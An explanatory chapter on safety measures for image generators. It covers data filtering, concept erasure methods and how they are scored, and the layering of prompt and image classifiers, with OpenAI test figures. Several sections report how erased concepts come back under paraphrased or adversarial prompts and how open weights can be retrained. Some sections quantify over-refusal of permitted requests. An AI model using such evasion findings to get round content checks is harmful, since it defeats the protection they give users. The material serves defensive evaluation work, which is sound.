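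A provider could be more explicit without writing a long policy. The snowman rule might read: "We don't make pictures that most viewers would take for a snowman, whatever the figure is made of. We do make pictures that only bring a snowman to mind, unless they are meant to upset a particular person." An image check can enforce the first sentence. Enforcing the second would require the rest of the conversation, and perhaps a complaint from the person who received the picture of the puddle.

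## Removing a concept from the model itself

If an image generator couldn't draw a snowman, the provider wouldn't need to recognise requests for one. A user would gain nothing by typing "sn0wman" or inventing a museum catalogue. Composition would be harder to stop, because the model would still have to draw snowballs, carrots and hats for permitted pictures. Most substitutes would still work too, since a sand figure and a puddle with a carrot in it aren't snowmen. A real museum couldn't get a picture of a snowman either, even if it could prove that its request was legitimate.

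*TEA* sets out two requirements for removing a concept. Let φ(y) be 1 if the picture y shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The concept risk of a model M is then

R(M) = E[φ(M(p))]

which is the share of prompts p, drawn from some chosen collection, that produce the concept. Removal is complete if this risk is small on prompts that used to produce the concept. The model must also stay useful, which means that it handles unrelated prompts as it did before.

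The measured risk depends heavily on the choice of prompts. A model might still produce a snowman for 1% of prompts that contain the word "snowman" and 50% of prompts that describe one without naming it. A developer who tested only the first kind would conclude that the removal had worked.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a concept out of a model is to leave examples of it out of the training data. OpenAI tried this with DALL·E 2, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI reports that it trained classifiers to find sexual and violent pictures and removed the ones they flagged.

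It started with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, then chose more pictures for people to label. To reduce false alarms, it set the classifier to flag almost everything suspicious and had people label the flagged pictures, most of which were harmless. To find pictures the classifier was missing, it trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which sexual or violent examples they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled collection for similar ones.

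OpenAI set the final filters to remove as much bad material as possible, even if that meant losing good material too. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures didn't break the content policy. OpenAI reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget something.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit content on request. But while the unfiltered version already favoured men for the prompt "a ceo", the filtered version drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the training captions by 14%, and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers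 might also be biased.

It corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence in training. A separate classifier looked at a picture x and estimated whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The picture's weight was

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gave a picture an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the picture's weight was 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counted four times as much in training.

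Suppose a provider starts with 1,000 winter photographs of children and 1,000 of adults, and filters out every photograph that contains a snowman. Children appear with snowmen more often, so the filter removes 600 photographs of children and 200 of adults. Children made up half the original photographs but make up only a third of those left. To restore the original balance, each remaining photograph of children gets a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5, and each one of adults gets (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. The 400 photographs of children and the 800 of adults then each count as 600.

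OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier for this. A perfect one would learn exactly which pictures the filter removes and give every surviving picture the same weight, which would correct nothing. A weaker classifier detects only broad differences, such as the shortage of women. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values.

However, reweighting can't restore pictures that the filter removed entirely, or make the filter more precise. When OpenAI loosened its broad filters for DALL·E 3 to keep more pictures of women, it added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. Loosening the filters also gave it more pictures to train on.

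Any change to a training-data filter means training the model again. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 with explicit pictures filtered out took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared this model with version 1.4 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from the older model and 417 from the newer one, a drop of a little under half. Users also complained that the filter had made the pictures worse.

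### Recombining what remains

A generator is useful largely because it can combine things it has learned separately. It can draw an astronaut riding a horse without having trained on such a picture. The same ability may let a model trained without pictures of snowmen draw a snowman from snow, balls and a carrot. The provider could also remove an ingredient such as snow from the training data, but the model would then be useless for pictures of skiing.

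Other ways of removing a concept have this problem too. An edit that breaks the link between the word "snowman" and its usual appearance doesn't remove the model's ability to stack round objects. A broad enough removal can work, but it also blocks harmless images. Researchers once trained a generator on data without any people and couldn't get it to draw anyone, but few customers would pay for a model with that limitation.

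Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, for legal and ethical reasons.

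Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned pictures, and the best found 94%. If 5% of a billion pictures showed children, it would leave 3 million of those in the dataset. The researchers conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to openly released ones, while making the models worse at related subjects such as playgrounds.

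The stand-in may be easier or harder to generate than the real material, so the study can't give an exact figure for the real risk. Its evidence about the filters is stronger because the 94% ceiling concerns real pictures of children and doesn't depend on the glasses.

### Teaching a model to avoid a concept

Concept erasure starts from a model that can already draw the prohibited thing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and inference-time intervention.

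Fine-tuning means training the model a little further. In a common version, the developer chooses a replacement, and the model learns to treat "snowman" as the original model treated "garden". Gandikota and colleagues developed a method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, that needs neither a replacement nor any training pictures. It needs only the name of the concept. The aim is to make a picture x less likely the more strongly it suggests the concept c:

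P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(c | x) is the original model's probability that c describes the picture x, and η sets the strength of the erasure. If two pictures were equally likely under the original model, but one had a 90% probability of being a snowman and the other 1%, erasing "snowman" with η = 1 makes the first picture 90 times less likely than the second.

A diffusion model works by predicting noise, so Gandikota and colleagues translate this aim into a new target for its predictions:

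ε_new(xₜ, c, t) ← ε_old(xₜ, t) − η · [ε_old(xₜ, c, t) − ε_old(xₜ, t)]

Here xₜ is the half-finished picture at step t. The original model predicts the noise as ε_old(xₜ, c, t) when given the prompt c, and as ε_old(xₜ, t) when given no prompt, so the difference in the brackets is the effect of the word "snowman". The edited model should learn to predict ε_new(xₜ, c, t) for that word.

A noise prediction consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose one of them is 0.20 without a prompt and 0.50 with the prompt "snowman", so the word's effect is 0.30. With η = 1, the new target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. With η = 2 it is −0.40, and with η = 0 it is 0.20, the same as without a prompt.

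Stable Diffusion amplifies this change when it draws, because it starts from the prediction without a prompt and adds the prompt's effect several times over. If it adds the effect three times, the original model uses 0.20 + 3 × 0.30 = 1.10. If the edit hasn't changed the prediction without a prompt, the edited model uses 0.20 + 3 × (−0.30) = −0.70, so the word "snowman" now pushes the picture away from a snowman.

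Gandikota and colleagues trained the edited model on half-finished pictures of the concept that it generated itself. For each picture, a frozen copy of the original model made the two predictions, and the edited model learned to match their combination. Training took only 1,000 updates.

The result depends on which layers of the model Gandikota and colleagues trained. The prompt enters through the cross-attention layers, so changing only those mostly affects pictures whose prompts name the concept. The researchers recommend this for removing a particular artist's style, because it leaves other styles almost untouched. Changing the other layers affects the concept even if the prompt doesn't mention it, which they recommend for nudity. But when they removed Van Gogh's style this way, pictures in other artists' styles also lost some of their character.

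Editing only the cross-attention layers is a bit like building a blocklist into the model. Under the snowman rule, the edit should handle a plain request for a snowman well, but a request for three stacked snowballs may not trigger it.

### Calculating the edit directly

A closed-form edit calculates the new weights in one go instead of training them step by step. It usually changes the matrices that cross-attention uses to turn each word's vector into keys and values. As *SPEED* (2025) explains, the calculation looks for a new matrix that minimises an erasure error plus a preservation error. In symbols, the total is

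Σᵢ ‖W·cᵢ − W₀·aᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W·rⱼ − W₀·rⱼ‖²

W₀ is the original matrix and W the new one. Each cᵢ is the vector of a concept to remove, aᵢ is the vector of its replacement, and each rⱼ is the vector of a concept to keep. The left-hand sum is small when W maps "snowman" close to where W₀ mapped "garden", and the right-hand sum is small when W maps "sledge" close to where W₀ did. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to a set of points, so a formula gives the answer immediately.

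The mathematics also helps explain why erasure damages related concepts. Suppose an edit must change the output for "snowman" by an amount δ, and all the vectors have length 1. If the developer lists nothing to preserve, the smallest edit that does this changes the output for any other word v by

δ · cos(angle between v and "snowman")

If "scarecrow" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "snowman", it gets 80% of the change made to "snowman", while a word at right angles to "snowman" isn't affected. Listing "scarecrow" among the concepts to keep reduces the damage, but no list can cover every concept. *SPEED* also reports that preservation errors add up as a developer removes more concepts, so a long list of prohibited things is harder to erase cleanly than a short one.

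### Steering while the picture forms

Inference-time intervention acts during image generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion, for example, steers each denoising step away from unsafe concepts, using a formula much like the one ESD uses in training. Other methods alter the prompt's vectors before the generator receives them. Because the weights stay the same, the provider can adjust the intervention at any time, or switch it off for a museum it has approved.

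DALL·E 3's classifier guidance, which helped reduce unintended racy pictures to 0.7% in OpenAI's test, is one of these methods. It steers a second attempt only when an image check has flagged the first picture, so other requests need no extra computation.

Steering of this sort can't be better than the classifier behind it, because a picture that the classifier misses never gets a second, steered attempt. An early version of OpenAI's racy-image classifier caught only one of 64 difficult test pictures, many of which contained just a small offensive area. To improve detection of such areas, OpenAI trained the classifier on harmless pictures with racy ones pasted into them, covering 20% of the surface. It also pasted harmless pictures into others, so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting that something had been pasted. This training raised the share of difficult pictures caught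 from 48.4% to 64.1%, and checking three overlapping crops of each picture raised it to 78.1%.

OpenAI claims only that guidance can nudge borderline pictures towards something more appropriate. The model can still draw everything it could before, so guidance works better for a user who wants a harmless picture, such as a picnic, than against one who is determined to get a prohibited one.

### How well erasure holds

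Early studies of erasure mostly checked whether a model would still draw a concept when asked for it by name. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) also used descriptions that don't name the concept. It tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including everyday objects, celebrities, art styles and logos, and used automatic classifiers to judge the pictures.

The table gives their results for everyday objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE and MACE are closed-form methods. The first two columns of numbers show how often the erased object still appeared, and the last two show how often the model correctly drew other objects.

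| Model | Erased object, by name | Erased object, by long description | Unrelated objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |

MACE almost eliminated the objects when the prompt named them, but they came back in 29.5% of the pictures made from long descriptions. That is still a large improvement on the unedited model. Whether it is enough depends on how many times a user can try. Creţu and colleagues judge a defence by the number of attempts an adversary needs, which follows from

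P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

where r is the chance of success in a single attempt. If attempts are independent and r is 29.5%, four attempts succeed at least once 75% of the time. At 1.4%, the figure is 5%.

Erasure worked worst for unsafe content, the category that matters most to a provider. With long descriptions, such content appeared in 39.4% of pictures from the unedited model and 34.5% after erasure with MACE. The results for celebrities look much better, but mainly because the unedited model couldn't draw the right person from a description either.

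Erasure can also fail when a prompt adds detail. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects of various sizes, colours and materials, such as a small red wooden car. The unedited model drew the objects about 92% of the time, and the edited models still drew them 23–35% of the time. Erasing a general category was even less reliable. Across six categories, models still drew specific members of the erased category, such as a car after "vehicle" was erased, more than 80% of the time.

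A model may stop drawing a concept without losing the ability to draw it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that destroy its knowledge of it. All seven methods they tested looked successful with ordinary prompts, which produced the erased concept in at most 4.4% of pictures. In one adversarial test, the concept returned in 71.2% of pictures after erasure with UCE but only 6.3% after STEREO, a method built to resist such attacks. But STEREO did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the model drew correctly 52.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% after UCE.

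Lu and colleagues also found that a method could withstand one test and fail another, so passing a single test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *TEA*'s concept risk has the same weakness, since any estimate covers only the prompts someone chose. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) still describes judging whether a concept is fully erased as a fundamental challenge, and leaves erasing combined concepts to future work.

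### What erasure costs

Erasing a concept needn't lower the overall quality of a model's pictures. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia found that most methods kept or improved a standard quality score, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures. But an average over many subjects can hide serious damage to a few, and the models in their tests struggled to draw a motorbike after losing "bicycle". *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) therefore adds a separate measure for related concepts, such as whether a model can still draw a camera after a developer erases "gun".

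Saha and colleagues found much greater damage. The unedited model drew the concepts that should have survived about 92% of the time, but the edited models drew them only 53–67% of the time. For MACE the figure was 55–58%, compared with 91.6% for unrelated objects in the table. Their prompts were more detailed, which may make them more sensitive to an edit, and included many close relatives of the erased object. They also found that attributes could end up on the wrong object. When they erased "couch" and asked for a blue couch next to a potted plant, the plant could turn blue.

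A model's general ability can collapse too. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that one method, SAeUron, erased its targets completely from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 25.75 to 14.07. The paper's own method, CeFlune, erased 96.83% and kept the score at 24.57, so the trade-off isn't equally bad for every method. CeFlune did about as well on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. But these results come from the new method's own developers, and the earlier retests of prompt checks showed how far such results can fall when other people run the tests.

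Erasure can also change how a model draws people, as data filtering did. In the tests by Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, ESD increased measured bias towards men in all five subject areas, while the other methods had mixed effects. A provider that erases a concept should therefore repeat OpenAI's "a ceo" test, even if the concept has nothing to do with gender.

Editing a model takes little time. Removing one object took 47 seconds with UCE and 839 seconds with ESD. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia also report that the edited models took roughly two to ten times as long to generate each picture. The slowdown is surprising for UCE, which only replaces numbers in existing matrices and so shouldn't add any work. UCE's generation time also varied between 5 and 20 seconds depending on the subject area, so the software around the model is a more likely cause than the erasure.

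Most of this evidence comes from old versions of Stable Diffusion. ESD's formula applies to noise predictions, so developers can't simply transfer it to an autoregressive generator such as the one in GPT-4o. A company with such a model would have to find another method and test it from scratch.

### Openly released weights

Erasure appeals most to developers who publish their models' weights, since they can't rely on a hosted service's checks. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for unsafe images, but users had the code and could easily disable it. Gandikota and colleagues argued in 2023 that removing a concept from the weights would solve this problem because it leaves no filter to switch off, and they described the edited weights as safe to distribute.

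The later evidence doesn't support that claim. Adversarial tests by Lu and colleagues recovered erased concepts from ESD as well as UCE, and Creţu and colleagues concluded that even a perfect data filter wouldn't secure an open model. People who have the weights can train the model further, so someone could use a folder of holiday photographs to teach it about snowmen again. The developer couldn't detect this or withdraw the copy.

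Creţu and colleagues propose that restoring a removed concept to an open model should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, that would be roughly 150,000 GPU-hours. ESD's edit takes about 14 minutes, and undoing such a small edit is unlikely to take years of computing. Some researchers are trying to make retraining harder. Kim and Qi describe one such method, IMMA, which alters a model's weights before release so that later attempts to teach it a concept work less well.

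Removing a concept before release can still help people who use an open model without modifying it and have no interest in restoring the concept. The removal makes them less likely to get a prohibited picture by accident.

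## How several checks work together

A company that hosts its own image generator doesn't have to remove a prohibited concept from it completely, because the company can also check each request and each finished picture. A check doesn't need to be perfect if another catches most of what it misses. But two checks can have the same weaknesses, and each will wrongly refuse some permitted requests.

### How OpenAI built the image check for DALL·E 3

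DALL·E 3's classifier for racy pictures has two parts. The larger is the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors, and training brings each picture's vector close to that of its own caption. For a batch of pictures with vectors zᵢ and captions with vectors uᵢ, training minimises

L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(zᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · uⱼ / τ) ]

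together with a matching sum that starts from the captions. The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption out of all those in the batch, and τ controls how strongly it favours the closest match. A photograph of a snowman therefore ends up near "a snowman in a garden" and far from "a red barn".

OpenAI left this encoder's weights unchanged and trained only a small model to turn the picture's vector into a risk score. Training a small model takes little compute, but the model can't recover details that the encoder left out.

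To correct the training labels it had taken from prompts, OpenAI sent the pictures to a Microsoft service that scores how racy each one is. The service also gives a yes-or-no result, but OpenAI found this unreliable. So it ranked the pictures by score, had people check a sample of 1,024, and used their answers to choose its own threshold for relabelling the rest.

The table shows how the classifier improved as OpenAI added each change to the previous ones. The middle column covers 64 difficult pictures, and the last shows how often the classifier flagged harmless pictures in a separate test.

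| Version | Difficult pictures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Labels taken mostly from prompts | 1 of 64 (1.6%) | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 of 64 (10.9%) | 16.9% |
| Labels cleaned using Microsoft's scores | 24 of 64 (37.5%) | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 31 of 64 (48.4%) | 10.6% |
| Cut-and-paste training pictures | 41 of 64 (64.1%) | 10.4% |
| Three crops of each picture | 50 of 64 (78.1%) | 10.4% |

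Cleaning the labels helped most. It caught 17 more of the difficult pictures and removed over 40% of the remaining false alarms.

Training on the cut-and-paste pictures, in which a racy image covers a fifth of a harmless one, helped the classifier catch another ten, but lowered its AUROC on the separate test from 95.7% to 95.6%. A team that tracked only the AUROC would have concluded that the new pictures were useless.

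The three crops deal with pictures that aren't square. A single crop from the centre leaves out the edges of a wide picture, so OpenAI also scored a crop from each end and used the highest of the three scores. This caught only one additional difficult picture with the first version of the classifier but nine with the improved version, presumably because the improved version could recognise what the extra crops showed.

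Taking the highest of three scores can only increase the number of pictures flagged, so the false-alarm rate should have risen. It didn't change, perhaps because the pictures in that test were square and all three crops were the same. If so, the test doesn't show how many false alarms extra crops would add for wide pictures. The detection rate is also uncertain, because a result of 78.1% on only 64 pictures is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 67% to 87%.

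### Safety reasoning models

A classifier of this kind learns its policy from labelled examples. If the provider decided to allow snowmen on Christmas cards, it would have to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. A safety reasoning model instead receives the written policy along with the content it judges, so the provider can change the rule by editing a sentence.

OpenAI built such a model, Safety Reasoner, for its own use and later released two open models based on it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, a developer supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded consistent judgements. The reasoning helps a developer find an ambiguous rule, although a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model reached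 its verdict that way.

The open models check text, while the model that monitors OpenAI's image service can also analyse images. It can therefore compare an uploaded image with the edited result, which a classifier trained only to recognise snowmen can't do.

A written policy is also useful for a new risk that has few examples. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0, an expert on biological weapons found that a few of its pictures were accurate enough to help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI adapted its existing policy on biological risks to images and had the safety reasoning model apply it to all inputs and outputs. It tested that model on 772 images in this category and reports recall and precision comparable to those of its text checks.

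Reasoning models are flexible, but they have drawbacks. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its reasoning models on complex risks. Reasoning also takes more computing power and time, and the delay matters more as generators get faster. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the Flare version can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. If a reasoning model took two seconds to examine that picture, the user would wait a third longer.

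A prompt check can avoid the delay by running while the generator works, but the provider then wastes computing power on each picture it refuses to show. A check of the finished picture can't start until the generator is done.

### Two ways to combine checks

A provider can refuse a request when either of two checks flags it, or only when both do. Suppose the checks catch shares r₁ and r₂ of violating requests and wrongly flag shares f₁ and f₂ of permitted ones. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are as follows.

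| Arrangement | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can refuse | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |
| Both must agree | r₁ · r₂ | f₁ · f₂ |

Suppose two checks each have 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. Refusing a request when either check flags it gives 99% recall and about 4% false alarms. Refusing only when both flag it gives 81% recall and 0.04% false alarms.

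The second arrangement also takes less computation, because a slow model examines only what a fast one has flagged. But the slow model cannot catch anything the fast one misses. OpenAI's image service uses the first arrangement. In Images 2.0, the safety reasoning model examined everything that reached the image tool, and either that model or the earlier classifiers could stop a request.

The formulas are usually too optimistic, because some cases are hard for every check. Suppose half of all violative requests are easy, so that each check misses 5% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 35%. Each check then misses 20% overall. If their mistakes were independent, two checks would both miss 4%, but the true figure is

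½ · 0.05² + ½ · 0.35² = 6.25%

A third check of the same quality would reduce this to 2.15%, not the 0.8% predicted by the independent formula. Each additional check therefore helps less than predicted, unless it has different weaknesses. For the snowman rule, an image check could complement a prompt check well, because three stacked snowballs are hard to recognise in a description but easy in a picture. Two image checks trained on the same photographs would probably both miss the puddle with a carrot in it.

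### What two checks caught in April 2026

OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 can be used to test how much the mistakes of a prompt check and an image check overlap. OpenAI ran both checks on every picture that its automatic grader had found violative, and reported how many each check caught and how many only the prompt check caught. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

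| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks caught it | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image check caught it | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt check caught it | 60 | 49 |
| Neither caught it | 27 | 58 |
| All violative pictures | 685 | 464 |

In instant mode, the image check caught 598 pictures and missed 87, while the prompt check caught 529 and missed 156. If the mistakes were independent, the number missed by both would be about

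685 · (87 / 685) · (156 / 685) = 19.8

The actual number was 27, so the two checks seem somewhat prone to missing the same pictures. The prompt check caught 78% of the pictures the image check caught, but only 69% of those the image check missed.

The evidence for this is weak, however. If the mistakes were independent, chance would typically move the count by about four either way, so 27 is only about two standard deviations above the expected count. In thinking mode, the image check missed 107 pictures and the prompt check missed 242. If those mistakes were independent, both checks would be expected to miss 55.8 of the same pictures. They actually missed 58, a difference that chance easily explains.

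Both results are much closer to what independent checks would produce than to complete overlap. With complete overlap, the prompt check would have caught nothing that the image check missed, and 87 pictures would have got through in instant mode and 107 in thinking mode. Although the prompt check is clearly the weaker of the two, adding it removed 69% of the image check's misses in instant mode and 46% in thinking mode.

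The prompt check did much worse in thinking mode, where it caught 47.8% of violative pictures instead of 77.2%. The image check fell less, from 87.3% to 76.9%. As suggested earlier, safe completion may have left only the less obvious cases. Thinking mode can also search the web and plan a picture in detail, so the user's prompt may describe less of what the picture will show.

All these figures depend on the grader, which may share weaknesses with the checks. In instant mode, it judged 2,427 pictures harmless. If 1% of those were violative and the checks missed half of them, about 12 more violative pictures would have got through, making 39 instead of 27. Using the consensus of ten verdicts reduces the grader's random mistakes but doesn't correct those it makes every time. Having people label a sample of the pictures the grader judged harmless would show how serious the problem is.

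### Results from September and November 2026

For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported the outcomes of adversarial prompts instead of the recall of each check. A prompt could lead to a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that the safeguards failed to stop. Unsafe pictures got through for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, the main model, and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The table shows the share of prompts with this outcome in each policy area.

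| Policy area | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Politics | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
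| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

Some of these differences amount to very few pictures. The extremism percentages are consistent with a test of 39 prompts, in which the apparent improvement from 2.56% to zero would be a single picture. The wrongdoing percentages are consistent with a test of 245 prompts, with six unsafe pictures from Images 2.0, seven from Sunburst and eight from Flare.

OpenAI tested the differences with an exact McNemar test, which suits two models that have received the same prompts. It ignores prompts on which both models did equally well or badly. Let b be the number on which only the old model failed, and c the number on which only the new one did. If the models were equally safe, each of these prompts would be like the toss of a coin, so for unequal b and c the probability of a split at least this uneven is

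p = 2 · Σₖ C(b + c, k) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, for k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of b + c. If only the old model failed on 12 prompts and only the new one failed on 5, p would be 0.14. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven, so this result would be weak evidence of an improvement.

None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown were statistically significant (p < 0.05). But Sunburst and Flare produced significantly more safe pictures overall than Images 2.0, and significantly fewer of their prompts ended in a block. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three would have reached significance by chance even if nothing had changed. It also warns that the automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts.

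The checks seem much stronger in some areas than in others. For sexual content with Sunburst, the service blocked 89.1% of prompts and showed an unsafe picture for 0.52%, so it blocked about 99% of the prompts that were either blocked or produced an unsafe picture. For wrongdoing, it blocked 10.2% and showed an unsafe picture for 2.86%, which makes the same ratio 78%. These ratios may overstate recall, since some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Perhaps a picture that gives instructions for a crime is harder to recognise than nudity, because recognising it depends on interpreting what the instructions achieve.

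OpenAI published newer figures in November with Images 2.6. Arab 48 reports that, in a test with 3,077 adversarial prompts, the safeguards failed to stop a picture that broke the rules for 1.72% of the prompts with the new Sunburst and 2.14% with the new Flare. Both rates are higher than those for Images 2.5 in September, but OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference when it compared the two generations directly.

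Comparing figures from different system cards is a poor way to track progress. With Images 2.0, violative pictures got past the checks in about 0.9% of instant-mode attempts in April and 1.64% in September's comparison, but OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards in between. A provider that wants to show a trend should run the old and new systems on the same test, as OpenAI did within each card. Even then, as Arab 48 reports, the results don't measure how often violative pictures reach ordinary users.

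### The price of stricter checks

The results for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include the rate of over-refusal, so they can't show whether a lower rate of unsafe pictures came with more refusals of permitted requests. OpenAI published both rates for GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. It tested the prompt and image checks alone, then allowed the chat model to refuse requests as well.

| Source of the test prompts | Avoided unsafe output, before → after | Didn't refuse permitted requests, before → after |
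|---|---|---|
| External red teamers | 95.5% → 97.1% | 94.1% → 85.6% |
| Automated red teaming | 96.9% → 97.5% | 89.9% → 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% → 93.2% | 99.6% → 99.3% |

On the red teamers' prompts, chat refusals cut unsafe output by about a third but more than doubled over-refusal. On the automated prompts, they cut unsafe output by less and raised over-refusal by nearly as much. The chat model decides before any image exists, so it has to refuse some prompts on suspicion when an image check could have found the result harmless.

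On prompts reflecting real-world use, the stricter system's benefit and drawback were both only 0.3 percentage points, so most people will hardly notice it. The drawback mainly affects people whose permitted requests resemble prohibited ones, such as an illustrator of war comics or the museum that wants a snowman.

The effect of chat refusals on permitted requests also varies by subject. For erotic content, chat refusals lowered the score for permitted requests by 2.8 points, from 91.2% to 88.4%, compared with a drop of 8.5 points across all subjects. They raised the safety score on human-written prompts from 97.1% to 97.9%. A provider could therefore keep chat refusals for subjects where they reduce the score for permitted requests only slightly, and rely more on image checks for other subjects.

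A provider sometimes has good reason to accept more false alarms. At launch, GPT-4o's image generator didn't let users edit photographs of real-looking children. OpenAI enforced this with a classifier set to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children, but 20% of the images it labelled that way showed something else. Some were probably young-looking adults, who then couldn't edit pictures of themselves.

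### Why most refusals can be wrong

When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct refusals, as in the earlier example of prohibited compositions. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 violate its policy, and its checks together catch 99% of violations and wrongly block 1% of acceptable prompts. They correctly block 990 prompts and wrongly block 9,990. Only about 9% of the refusals are correct, even though the checks classify 99% of all prompts correctly.

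The share of refusals that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of prompts that violate the policy, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = π · r / [π · r + (1 − π) · f]

Perfect recall would block ten more violating prompts but raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 50%, and reaching 90% would require a rate of about 0.011%.

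The precision OpenAI reported for its classifier for photographs of children depends partly on how common such photographs were in the test set. They made up more than a quarter of it, and the reported numbers imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of the other images. If only 5% of users' uploads showed children, precision would fall from 80% to about 35%.

Reviewing flagged prompts a second time can reduce wrong blocks. Suppose a slower model reviews the 10,980 blocked prompts in the example, confirms 95% of the correct blocks and 5% of the wrong ones, and releases the rest. About 940 correct blocks and 500 wrong ones remain, so precision rises to 65%. The slower model examines only about 1% of all prompts, but it releases about 50 violating ones that had been caught. The improvement is also likely to be smaller in practice, because both models may well misjudge the same harmless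 prompts.

High precision is possible for narrow categories. OpenAI (2026) published a model card in November for a classifier that finds and scores images of child sexual abuse so that human reviewers know which to examine first. Reviewers confirmed 72% of its alerts in a test on images from live services, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% compared with OpenAI's existing system, while finding about as many abusive ones. If these figures describe similar images, the existing system's precision was about 37%.

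A provider can also improve precision by looking at an account's history. In OpenAI's September test, Sunburst's safeguards blocked about 22 of every 100 adversarial prompts. If false alarms occurred at random on 1% of innocent requests, an innocent user would expect one refusal in 100 requests and would almost never reach ten. Ten refusals in 100 requests are therefore much stronger evidence of abuse than one.

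Even so, account monitoring may come too late. At the September rates, a persistent adversary would reach the tenth block after about 46 attempts and by then would have a 40% chance of having obtained a violative picture, if attempts were independent. False alarms also cluster in certain accounts. The illustrator of war comics might trigger the same one all afternoon, so a person should review the account before the provider suspends it.

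## Testing safeguards and turning findings into repairs

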